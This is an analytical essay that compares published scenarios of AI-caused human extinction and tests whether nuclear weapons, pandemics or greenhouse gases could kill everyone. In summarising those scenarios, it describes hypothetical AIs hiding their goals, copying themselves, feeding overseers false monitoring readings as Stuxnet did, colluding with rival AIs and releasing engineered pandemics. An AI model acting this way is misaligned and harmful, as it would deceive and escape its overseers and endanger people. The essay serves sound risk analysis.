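An AI that kills its power-station workers has to replace them, and two scenarios from outside the AI companies deal with this directly. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, imagines a world in which nanotechnology does not work and no AI can become vastly more intelligent than people. Like Karnofsky, he does not ask why an AI would want to kill anyone. His scenario goes like this:

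1. An AI takes power in one country, by persuasion and with human help, and rules in secret through human politicians.
2. It builds a large robotic economy there.
3. It attacks everyone else with a combination of biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

Turchin separates three easily confused cases. An AI could kill everyone without robots if it didn't aim to survive. It could also keep people alive and rule them, and it wouldn't need robots because it could make people do the work. It needs a robotic economy only if it is to keep operating in a world without people, which is the case most versions of the extinction argument require.

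Nanotechnology would have provided this out of sight within weeks. Ordinary robots are slower and much easier to notice. Turchin guesses that they might take about a year, with computer-chip factories as the main difficulty, and he says that the robotic economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world's. He admits that hiding this growth could be difficult, but he understates the problem. Even a country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would have to quadruple its economy in about a year without making its neighbours suspicious. The delay would also give other AIs time to take over other countries, so the world might end up with several AI governments watching each other.

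*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, has a neater solution in which humans willingly build the robots themselves. An AI begins as an adviser to an AI company whose staff rely on it without understanding it. It secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, then persuades one company to let it produce helpful robots. The robots sell well, and within a few years all the great powers depend on them for their economies and armies. The AI may arrange a war to speed this up.

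The title refers to how Stuxnet showed Iranian technicians false readings while it damaged their centrifuges. In the scenario, people monitor the robotic economy through systems the AI has subverted in the same way. According to the post, "the hard part of killing humanity at this point is automating the economy". Once that has happened, the AI has many ways to kill everyone, and it hardly matters which one it picks.

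This scenario doesn't need secret factories, but it assumes an AI that is already superhuman, understands its strategic position and wants everyone dead. Not all of its weapons exist yet, since the post relies on "fairly straightforward advances" in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots.

The post's historical precedents also fit disempowerment better than extinction. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with a few large advantages, and humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in a century without setting out to. Both make it easier to believe that a more capable side wins by ordinary methods. But well over a million people still speak the Aztecs' language, and a fifth of the chimpanzees survive. The post predicts either extinction or some kind of captivity, which is a weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

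In the comments, one reader made the good objection that the story "concedes the entire argument" to people who want to regulate dangerous uses of AI but not its intelligence. The AI needs robot factories, military drones and biological laboratories, so it fails if people keep control of those or if somebody else's AI intervenes. Another reader doubted that an AI that already ran everything would have much reason to kill the remaining people. Neither objection is decisive, since the AI in the story gains control of the machinery by being useful and trusted. But both objections address particular steps in the story, so readers could not have raised them against the bare claim that "it could happen".

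### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which hides its goals, copies itself onto other computers, and acquires money and human helpers. It then secretly causes a pandemic.

The pandemic leaves people short of workers and dependent on AI for medical treatment, so they willingly hand over more computers and robots. It is not meant to kill everyone. Extinction comes later, after Sable has become far more capable and no longer needs people, through the speculative inventions that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their online supplement.

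In this scenario, the AI uses an existing means to get most of the way to disempowering humanity and relies on speculative technology for the rest. I think this is more believable than a plague that leaves no survivors, and it explains who runs the power stations in the meantime. But it only partly answers the charge that proponents rely on technology nobody has built. A critic who accepts everything up to the inventions has accepted a catastrophe and probably the loss of human control, but has no reason yet to accept that everyone dies.

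### A forecast with dates

A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* drew a useful distinction between forecasting and exploratory engineering, which works out what would follow from assumptions that may never hold in reality. Karnofsky and Turchin are both doing exploratory engineering. *AI 2027* is a forecast. Its five authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 and gave their goal as predictive accuracy. (2027 was the year they thought most likely for human-level AI, but not their median, which was somewhat later.)

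They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027. By September its best AI, Agent-4, has goals that nobody intended. Researchers find evidence that it is working against them, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the ending where OpenBrain carries on racing, events go as follows:

- *Late 2027:* Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US officials.
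- *2028:* The US and China set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month.
- *2029:* The two countries sign a peace deal in which a single new AI replaces both of theirs. The American and Chinese AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves.
- *2030:* The new AI runs out of room to expand, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors.

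In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, and people keep control.

*AI 2027* tries to keep the means ordinary. Agent-5 lobbies and plays office politics, but the scenario doesn't claim that an AI could talk anybody into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. The robots come before the weapon, so the AI no longer needs people by the time it kills them. The rival AIs strike a bargain with each other at humanity's expense, whereas in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* one AI infiltrates its rivals.

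AI 2027 gives too little support for the growth of its robot economy. It notes that the world economy now takes about twenty years to double, but that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It concludes that a robotic economy might also copy itself in less than a year, though it acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict. But a car factory doesn't make other car factories, and it buys its steel and components from other firms.

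Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes a different part of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He says that the biological attack is "far from the slam-dunk" the scenario describes, and that Kokotajlo and colleagues have given superhuman AI to only one side. He wants to see what happens when the defenders have it too. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that by 2030 in their scenario the defenders' AIs have all changed sides. That reply concerns the agent and leaves open whether the weapon would work against people with any competent help.

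The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the scenario masterful as vivid writing but dead on arrival as scientific analysis, because it contains no serious comparison with other scenarios and no tree of possibilities with probabilities attached. His criticism seems right about the ending but is too harsh about the earlier years, because that part of the scenario is full of predictions that anyone could check.

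### How the predictions have done

The authors checked them in February 2026. By their own reckoning, AI had progressed through 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had predicted on quantitative measures, while most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. The details in the AI Futures Project's grading are mixed:

- They predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of software engineering, and the best actual score was 74.5%.
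- They predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- They put the leading company's valuation at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October.
- They imagined the leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, and the real gap was more like 0–2 months.

The group graded its own predictions, which has obvious problems, and the score depends a good deal on the choice of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%. To its credit, the group explains why it preferred the lower figure.

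They pushed their dates back during 2025. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought them forward again, and Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The larger change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately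 slow down. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

There are reasons to be careful with the METR figure. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. METR also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence. Still, the forecasters have done what Popper asked of people who revise a theory, by replacing a prediction that was running late with one that could fail within about a year.

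All this makes *AI 2027* much more falsifiable than the other scenarios, but the predictions tested so far, on benchmark scores, revenues and research speed, bear only on when a very capable agent might arrive. They don't test what it would want, whether it would make a secret bargain with a Chinese AI or whether a biological attack would work. Some of the later steps can be checked too. If superhuman AI arrives on schedule but nobody is making roughly a million robots a month about a year later, the scenario's route to extinction will be in doubt, because its AI does not dare to kill people until it can replace them.

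### What the public heard in September 2026

Few people read scenarios of this length, and most who heard the extinction argument in September 2026 probably encountered something much shorter. That month Jacob Coxon of Anthropic warned that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", and journalists had to explain what he was worried about. Axios, for example, published *Here's how AI could kill us all* within a day or so.

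Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. A rogue AI might escape oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. It might then develop biological or chemical weapons for "nefarious actors", cripple infrastructure with a massive cyberattack, or concentrate power in a way that brings down civilisation. The article says AI would first have to get much better at several things, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems.

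The article fairly summarises what many experts worry about, but it falls short of its headline. It names the means and the agent but almost none of the steps that would lead to extinction. One of its examples has a rogue AI making weapons for human villains, which confuses misalignment with misuse. A crippled power grid or a collapsed civilisation would be a catastrophe, but the article doesn't explain how either would kill everyone. Ng could make the same complaint about it that he made in 2023.

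Axios acknowledges that "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for somebody's estimate of the risk, can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. The estimates it lists, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, may therefore refer to different outcomes.

### What AI adds to each of the four means

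Engineered pandemics cause most of the deaths in these scenarios. The precedents are natural pandemics and the biological weapons programmes of several states. An AI would add scientific skill and the ability to act in many places at once. In Turchin's version and in *AI 2027*, it would also use drones to hunt for survivors. Whether this would kill everyone is still speculative, and none of these writers offers much evidence that it would. *AI 2027* describes over several pages how the AI gains people's trust but covers the death of humanity in a few sentences.

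*Manipulation* has the most precedents, since rulers have always had bad advisers. A single adviser for everybody would be new. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day, so the same AI hears from most of the senior people in government and can trade favours between them. The speculative part is that this works on rival governments simultaneously and that the people who notice can't stop it. I find this more plausible than the perfect plague, although manipulation only gives an AI control and does not kill anyone.

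Hackers have sabotaged infrastructure, with Stuxnet as the standard example, and an AI could do the work of a great many skilled hackers at once. But sabotage plays a small part in these scenarios as a way of killing people, because an AI that cut off the world's power would also lose its own. The AIs mostly use hacking to hide, to steal computing and to get inside their rivals' systems. One reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggested that AIs could starve most of humanity by halting food production and transport, but thought that they would then have no need to kill the survivors. Whether an AI could take lasting control of infrastructure remains speculative.

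The best precedent for *economic control* may be the East India Company, a trading firm that ended up ruling much of India with its own army. It shows that a company can turn commercial power into political power while its home government allows it and takes a share of the profits. An AI would also have workers it could copy and would not have to pay. But the East India Company needed huge numbers of people, and every other business in history has needed at least some. Nobody has ever seen an economy run without people, and in most of these scenarios the AI must have one before it can kill us without endangering itself.

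These four means are usually stages of one plan. The AI uses manipulation and economic control to get robots, hacking to keep people from noticing, and disease to kill them. A proponent who lists all four may therefore appear to have four independent routes to extinction, when the published scenarios mostly contain one.

### From speculative technology to a speculative agent

In scenarios that replace nanotechnology with familiar means, most of the speculation is now about the AI rather than the technology it uses. Viruses, drones and lobbyists all exist, but nobody has seen an AI that wants to get rid of humanity, plans for years, hides the plan from everyone, wins over or outwits every other AI and can then run the world's industry by itself.

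Replacing Yudkowsky's nanotechnology with existing means removes one speculative assumption, and his story also needed a formidable agent. But the writers who made the agent more modest had to add a different assumption. Without superintelligence, Karnofsky had to assume that a vast population of AIs would act together, and Turchin had to assume a secret industrial boom. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* keeps its AI vastly superhuman, so its scenario depends less on everything else. The robots are a partial exception to this move away from speculative technology, since much of the speculation is now about them. They are at least buildable in principle, and the dispute is about how quickly and how completely they could replace us.

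This still helps anyone who wants to test the argument, because researchers can already measure some of the agent's abilities. It also means that the existing-means reply is strongest on the less important half of the disagreement, which it settles by showing that the weapons are real.

The table sets out the scenarios by part, with the main assumptions in italics.

| Scenario | Means | Agent | Steps | Outcome | Dates |
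|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on Cold Takes | Military force, hacking, bioweapons or a mixture | *Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, hostile and united* | Earn money, recruit people, *secure a headquarters* | Everyone killed, enslaved or contained | *About 2036*, for illustration |
| Turchin | Biological and nuclear weapons, drones | *A hostile AI, not vastly smarter than people* | Take over one country, *build a robotic economy unnoticed* | *Extinction* | None, but about a year for the robots |
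| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | Drones, robots, bioweapons or others | *A hostile, vastly superhuman strategist* | Infiltrate AI companies, *automate the world economy with human consent* | Extinction or captivity | None, but a few years for the robots |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story | A pandemic, then *speculative inventions* | *A hostile AI that becomes a superintelligence* | Escape, gain helpers, *make people dependent on AI* | *Extinction* | None |
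| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Biological weapons, drones | *Superintelligences that bargain with each other against people* | Automate AI research, win trust, *build a self-sufficient robot economy* | *Extinction* | 2027 to 2030 |
| Axios | Biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, concentrated power | Human villains or *a rogue AI* | Evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown | Extinction in the headline, catastrophe in most of the examples | Within a decade |

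## Whether the named means could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, is the fullest attempt to check whether existing means could kill everyone. They examine whether AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, came to the project more worried about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. He describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

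### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

The team started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

This hypothesis is the opposite of the proponents' existence claim, so a single successful scenario would refute it, and the team looked for one. Showing that three means failed could not have proved the hypothesis, because a fourth might succeed. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that would *probably* kill everyone would not refute it. The team's findings about each means are more useful than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

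The RAND team counted only the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause this, leaving aside whether it would try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. Under the RAND team's rule, an AI that left 50,000 survivors who could never rebuild would not have caused extinction. The rule is right for testing a claim about extinction, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone should worry.

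Sienicki and Sienicki also explain why extinction needs its own argument. A proponent has to show that the harm spreads, that people fail to stop it, and that the survivors fail to adapt or recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, so proof that a weapon would kill billions does not show that it would kill the rest.

### Nuclear weapons

The main constraint on nuclear extinction is the number of warheads. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000. Vermeer considers a scenario in which an AI launches them all, and concludes that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

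Nobody knows whether people would survive such a meteor, so the comparison is less comforting than it sounds. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review of what could kill everyone, reports that scholars disagree. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), thinks the risk of extinction would be high, while others think some populations would survive.

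One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects much less soot and a milder nuclear winter. Even the pessimistic estimate leaves about 3 billion people alive, roughly the world's population in 1960. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects it would leave people much less able to deal with whatever came next.

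The RAND team examined three ways that AI might bring about a nuclear war: governments could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That conclusion applies only to existing constraints, and it would need to be reassessed if the world again had more than 70,000 warheads, as it did in the 1980s.

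A nuclear war could therefore very plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it is unlikely to kill everyone. A proponent who names it as a means of extinction has made a claim that critics can test, and the evidence counts against it.

### Counting the survivors of a pandemic

The RAND team took pathogens more seriously. Vermeer explains the difficulty with some arithmetic:

survivors = population × (1 − share killed)

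With a population of about 8.2 billion, the results are as follows.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If he is right, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. He also thinks that pathogens with "nearly 100 percent lethality" could probably be designed, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But "nearly 100 percent" could mean 99% or 99.9999%, and a pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave ten thousand times as many people alive as one that killed 99.9999%.

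The share killed is also a product of two other numbers:

share killed = share infected × share of the infected who die

A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 8.2 million survivors if it missed one person in a thousand, and 8,200 if it missed one in a million. So once a disease is lethal enough, making it deadlier hardly reduces the number of survivors, and whether it could kill everyone depends mainly on whether it infects everyone.

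No pandemic in history has come close to killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that the epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. A disease that killed 90% of people worldwide would leave 820 million survivors, about 100,000 times too many for extinction. He knows of no credible work that describes how a *natural* pandemic could plausibly be the main cause of human extinction. An engineered pandemic could be worse than any natural one, but it would have to be far deadlier than any in history to kill everyone.

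The arithmetic doesn't account for where the survivors are. If 8,200 survivors were scattered at random, a city of nine million would have about nine of them, who might never find each other, let alone anybody from the next city. The 8,200 would have much better prospects together on an island with farms and fishing boats. So if survivors were scattered at random, humanity could go extinct at a death rate somewhat lower than 99.9999%. In practice, though, many survivors would already be together, because whole communities would escape infection.

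### Why isolated communities are the hard part

The RAND team saw isolated communities as the key limitation. If a disease were killing everyone else, some people would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Isolation worked in 1918 for American Samoa, which kept ships away and recorded no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

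RAND's *The New Bioweapons* points out that COVID-19 reached remote Antarctic research stations and isolated Amazonian tribes, which is a good reason not to rely on remoteness alone. But the great majority of people infected with COVID-19 survived, so governments had limited reason to cut off all outside contact, and most eventually stopped trying. They would presumably try harder if failure meant certain death.

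How much warning people get probably matters more than how far away they live. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from other researchers. In one, a fast outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing. In the other, most of humanity catches a disease before anybody notices it. The second would give people much less chance to isolate themselves. But the researchers who proposed these scenarios present both as routes to the collapse of civilisation, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

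An AI trying to kill everyone would have to act again after the pandemic, and from a weaker position, because the people who ran the power stations and data centres would be dead or in hiding. The RAND team, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Turchin thought an AI that didn't mind dying could kill everyone without robots. But if the RAND team is right, even that AI would need robots or some other substitute for human workers, because it would have to outlast most of humanity to hunt down the survivors.

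It is also unclear why an AI would kill the survivors of a pandemic. MIRI argues that an AI would have a reason to remove people who might build a competitor, but a few thousand farmers on an island are not going to build a superintelligence. The AI might destroy them later by using up the planet's resources, as MIRI expects, but then the pandemic would not have caused the extinction.

In its report, the RAND team was "not able to determine" whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Both views are far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares need, and also from Ng's comparison with aliens.

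### Estimates and sceptics

Other researchers disagree greatly about the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 1 in 30 over the next century, against about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) makes the common mistake of listing these as probabilities of human extinction. Ord's figures also cover the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse that people survive but never recover from.

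*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament in which specialists in biological risk gave a median probability of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.01%. The two groups had the chance to argue with each other and still differed by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that nobody has very good evidence. Specialists know more about pathogens, but people who worry about a danger are also more likely to specialise in it, and superforecasters' track records don't cover extinctions.

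These numbers don't directly measure whether an AI could kill everyone, because they also reflect the chance that nobody ever tries to cause extinction, which is presumably high. In the existing-means reply, we suppose that a very capable AI does try. Someone could consistently put the overall risk at 0.01% and still think that such an attempt would often succeed.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that Ord has not justified his estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad finds no detailed case behind the considerations Ord offers. Ord worries about laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous for research, but does not explain how this leads to a figure as high as 1 in 30. He suggests that states might develop catastrophic pathogens as a deterrent, but says little about how they would overcome the difficulties of making them.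 He also expects cheaper biotechnology to put terrible weapons within reach of small groups, although many experts doubt that it would let them create anything radically new.

Ord's reply to the last point would probably be about numbers. In an interview that Thorstad quotes, he says that as the technology spreads, the pool of people who could include somebody with "omnicidal tendencies" becomes thousands or millions of times larger. Such people do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon, and wanted to wipe out everybody except its own members. (There were several thousand of them, so had it succeeded, it would have left about as many people as Vermeer thinks could revive the species.)

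A larger pool of attackers means more attempts, but not more effective weapons. If no disease could kill more than 99% of people, a million attackers who each released one would still face the problem of the island. Ord's point is much stronger as an argument about catastrophe, because a single moderately successful attack could kill millions.

The record of human attempts also favours the sceptics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history killed five people, in 2001. This suggests people who have the skill rarely have the motive. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the extinction argument assumes the AI has a motive, and an AI might also supply the skill to people who lack it.

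In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes with approval two objections from another sceptic, the computational biologist Claus Wilke. The first is that nobody has done the basic science needed to build an extinction-level virus, and that believing an AI could work it out without extensive experiments is closer to religion than to science. This doesn't apply to an AI that can run the experiments, or get people to run them. The second is that the virus that killed the most people would be a good deal less lethal than most people imagine. In the formula above, raising the share of the infected who die tends to lower the share of people infected, because a disease that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread and frightens everyone else into taking precautions. This tendency is a real obstacle to extinction by contagion, though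 it can have exceptions.

The best evidence for the other side appeared after Thorstad wrote. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards a type of synthetic organism that nobody has yet made. *The Four Pillars* (ASB 2025) describes the worst case as a single organism that could kill people, animals and plants and might spread worldwide within months. A community that had shut out every visitor could still lose its crops and livestock. If such an organism is possible, and as bad as the biologists fear, the usual limits on contagion would not protect us very well. But it is at best a buildable means, not an existing one, so a proponent who relies on it partly returns to the speculative technology that critics objected to.

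### Geoengineering

The third means came closest to refuting the RAND team's hypothesis. Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to wherever was still habitable, including the poles. Ord also considers the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, although other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

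However, industry can already make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's annual plastic production would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

A pandemic is an unreliable way to kill everyone because disease has to spread from one person or place to another, and a community can keep it out by isolating itself. Isolation wouldn't protect a community from a hotter climate, and survivors would need artificial shelter and food that didn't depend on the weather, probably for many generations.

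The falsification is only "potential" because the hypothesis concerned AI, and the team thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing the effect. People could presumably cause it themselves if they were determined enough. So the scenario is physically possible, but it is doubtful whether an AI could bring it about before anyone stopped it.

It would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing thousands of tonnes of a banned industrial gas a year, and other researchers soon traced much of it to eastern China. Vermeer's scenario needs more than ten thousand times as much. But the emissions had been rising for about five years before the 2018 report, so the monitoring was slow to detect them.

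Geoengineering has the best physical claim of any existing means to be able to kill everyone, but proponents of the existing-means reply rarely mention it. Of the four means they usually list, the RAND team examined only pandemics. Proponents who want to use the lower-bound argument would do better to start from geoengineering than from a perfect plague, although they would then have to explain how the AI kept an enormous chemical industry secret.

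The team's three verdicts also suggest that claims like these can be tested. The team rejected nuclear weapons as a means of extinction, left pathogens undecided, and found geoengineering physically capable of causing it. It reached these verdicts by counting warheads, survivors and tonnes of gas, without putting anybody in danger. The verdict on pathogens rests heavily on judgement, and another team might decide differently. But the method answers Ng's complaint about proving a negative, at least for means that a proponent has named.

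### Several disasters at once

An AI could use more than one means. The RAND team acknowledges that a capable adversary might do this, and that a less lethal disease might be enough if another attack followed it. They add that a small population living in the ruins would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The numbers show why this matters. If one disaster killed 99% of people, a second killed 99% of the survivors and a third did the same again, the share left alive would be:

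0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Three disasters that would each leave millions of people alive on their own could together leave only one person in a million, or 8,200 people, and bring humanity close to extinction.

But the multiplication assumes that each disaster kills the same share of whoever is left, and the survivors of the first would not be typical. Many would have survived because they lived far from everyone else, which would help them survive the second disaster too, but hunger and a shortage of doctors would make them more vulnerable. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that coinciding disasters probably made some past mass extinctions worse, and he considers combinations the most plausible way for a pathogen to contribute to human extinction. He still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together.

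### Four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means, and that it would fail if it lacked even one:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

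As in the published scenarios, manipulation and control of infrastructure are steps toward using a deadlier means. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement is a stronger motive than the standard extinction argument needs. MIRI expects people to die because a superintelligence is indifferent to them. The RAND team found that extinction by these three means would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Indifference might be enough for an AI that was covering the planet with its own factories, but spreading a plague to every island would take deliberate effort. Proponents who replace speculative technology with existing means therefore need either an AI that specifically intends to kill everyone or a later step in which the plague's survivors die from the AI's indifference. *Yes RAND,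 AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, takes the second approach and argues that an AI already in control could take its time killing the survivors.

People could watch for the other requirements by monitoring which weapons and factories AI systems can access, testing whether the systems deceive their users, and tracking how much essential work still needs people. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help against human attackers too.

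How long people would have to respond depends on when they start counting. A pandemic might leave them only weeks or months after the first cases, while producing enough greenhouse gas would probably take years. An AI that needed to outlast its human workers would first need a large robotic economy, which nobody could build quickly. Its construction should give the longest warning, if people recognise it as one. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which they might not, because they buy the robots themselves and are delighted with them.

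## Whether AI has the abilities the scenarios need

The existing-means scenarios depend on abilities that people can already test for, such as skill in practical biology or in changing people's minds. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* tells a short takeover story, lists the dangerous capabilities the story needs and charts them over time. It claims that once AIs have those capabilities, "takeover scenarios like this one become possible".

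That is a claim about possibility, so it could still be true even if an AI had every ability on the list for decades. A missing ability is more informative, because it for now rules out any scenario that needs it.

Some experiments measure *uplift*, which is how much AI help increases a person's success at a task. Others measure what an AI can do alone when a person tells it to. Very few show an AI acting alone against its makers' wishes, which is what the extinction argument is about. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns uplift or AIs following instructions.

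### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest thing to a human test of these scenarios. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts its history. The cult was founded in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their 20s and 30s, and some had scientific expertise. At first its leaders only predicted the end of the world, but they set out to cause it after they failed to win political power in 1990. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, tried to develop missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

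Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and its biological attacks, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. So a group with the motive, the money and the trained staff killed roughly one person for every 100,000 it could in theory have killed, and it fell much further short of causing extinction.

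AI would remove some of the obstacles the cult faced. It could have given the leaders good scientific advice and told them when a project was failing, which members may have been reluctant to do. A group that gets its expertise from a computer also needs fewer scientists, which leaves fewer people who might go to the police. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

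Other obstacles would remain, since a chatbot doesn't supply premises, equipment or manual skill, and neighbours might still notice the smell and complain. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that society has other defences, such as controls on equipment, police work and its own AI. He expects these to work in the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up if the technology improved very suddenly.

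Aum is a case of misuse, and it is better evidence about catastrophe than about extinction, because even a more competent Aum would still have had to reach the isolated communities that make extinction by disease so difficult. The case also gives a reason to distrust any argument that concludes a group could have done something just because it had the knowledge.

### Novices in a real laboratory

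Whether AI can supply laboratory skill is testable, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

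Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better at some individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

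It would be easy to read too much into the headline result, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A likelihood ratio shows how much the result is worth. If AI were useless, a trial like this would find no significant effect about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still find nothing 64% of the time, and if it tripled them, 27% of the time:

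- doubled odds against no effect: 0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67
- tripled odds against no effect: 0.27 / 0.95 ≈ 0.28

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple a novice's odds, and weak evidence that they did not double them.

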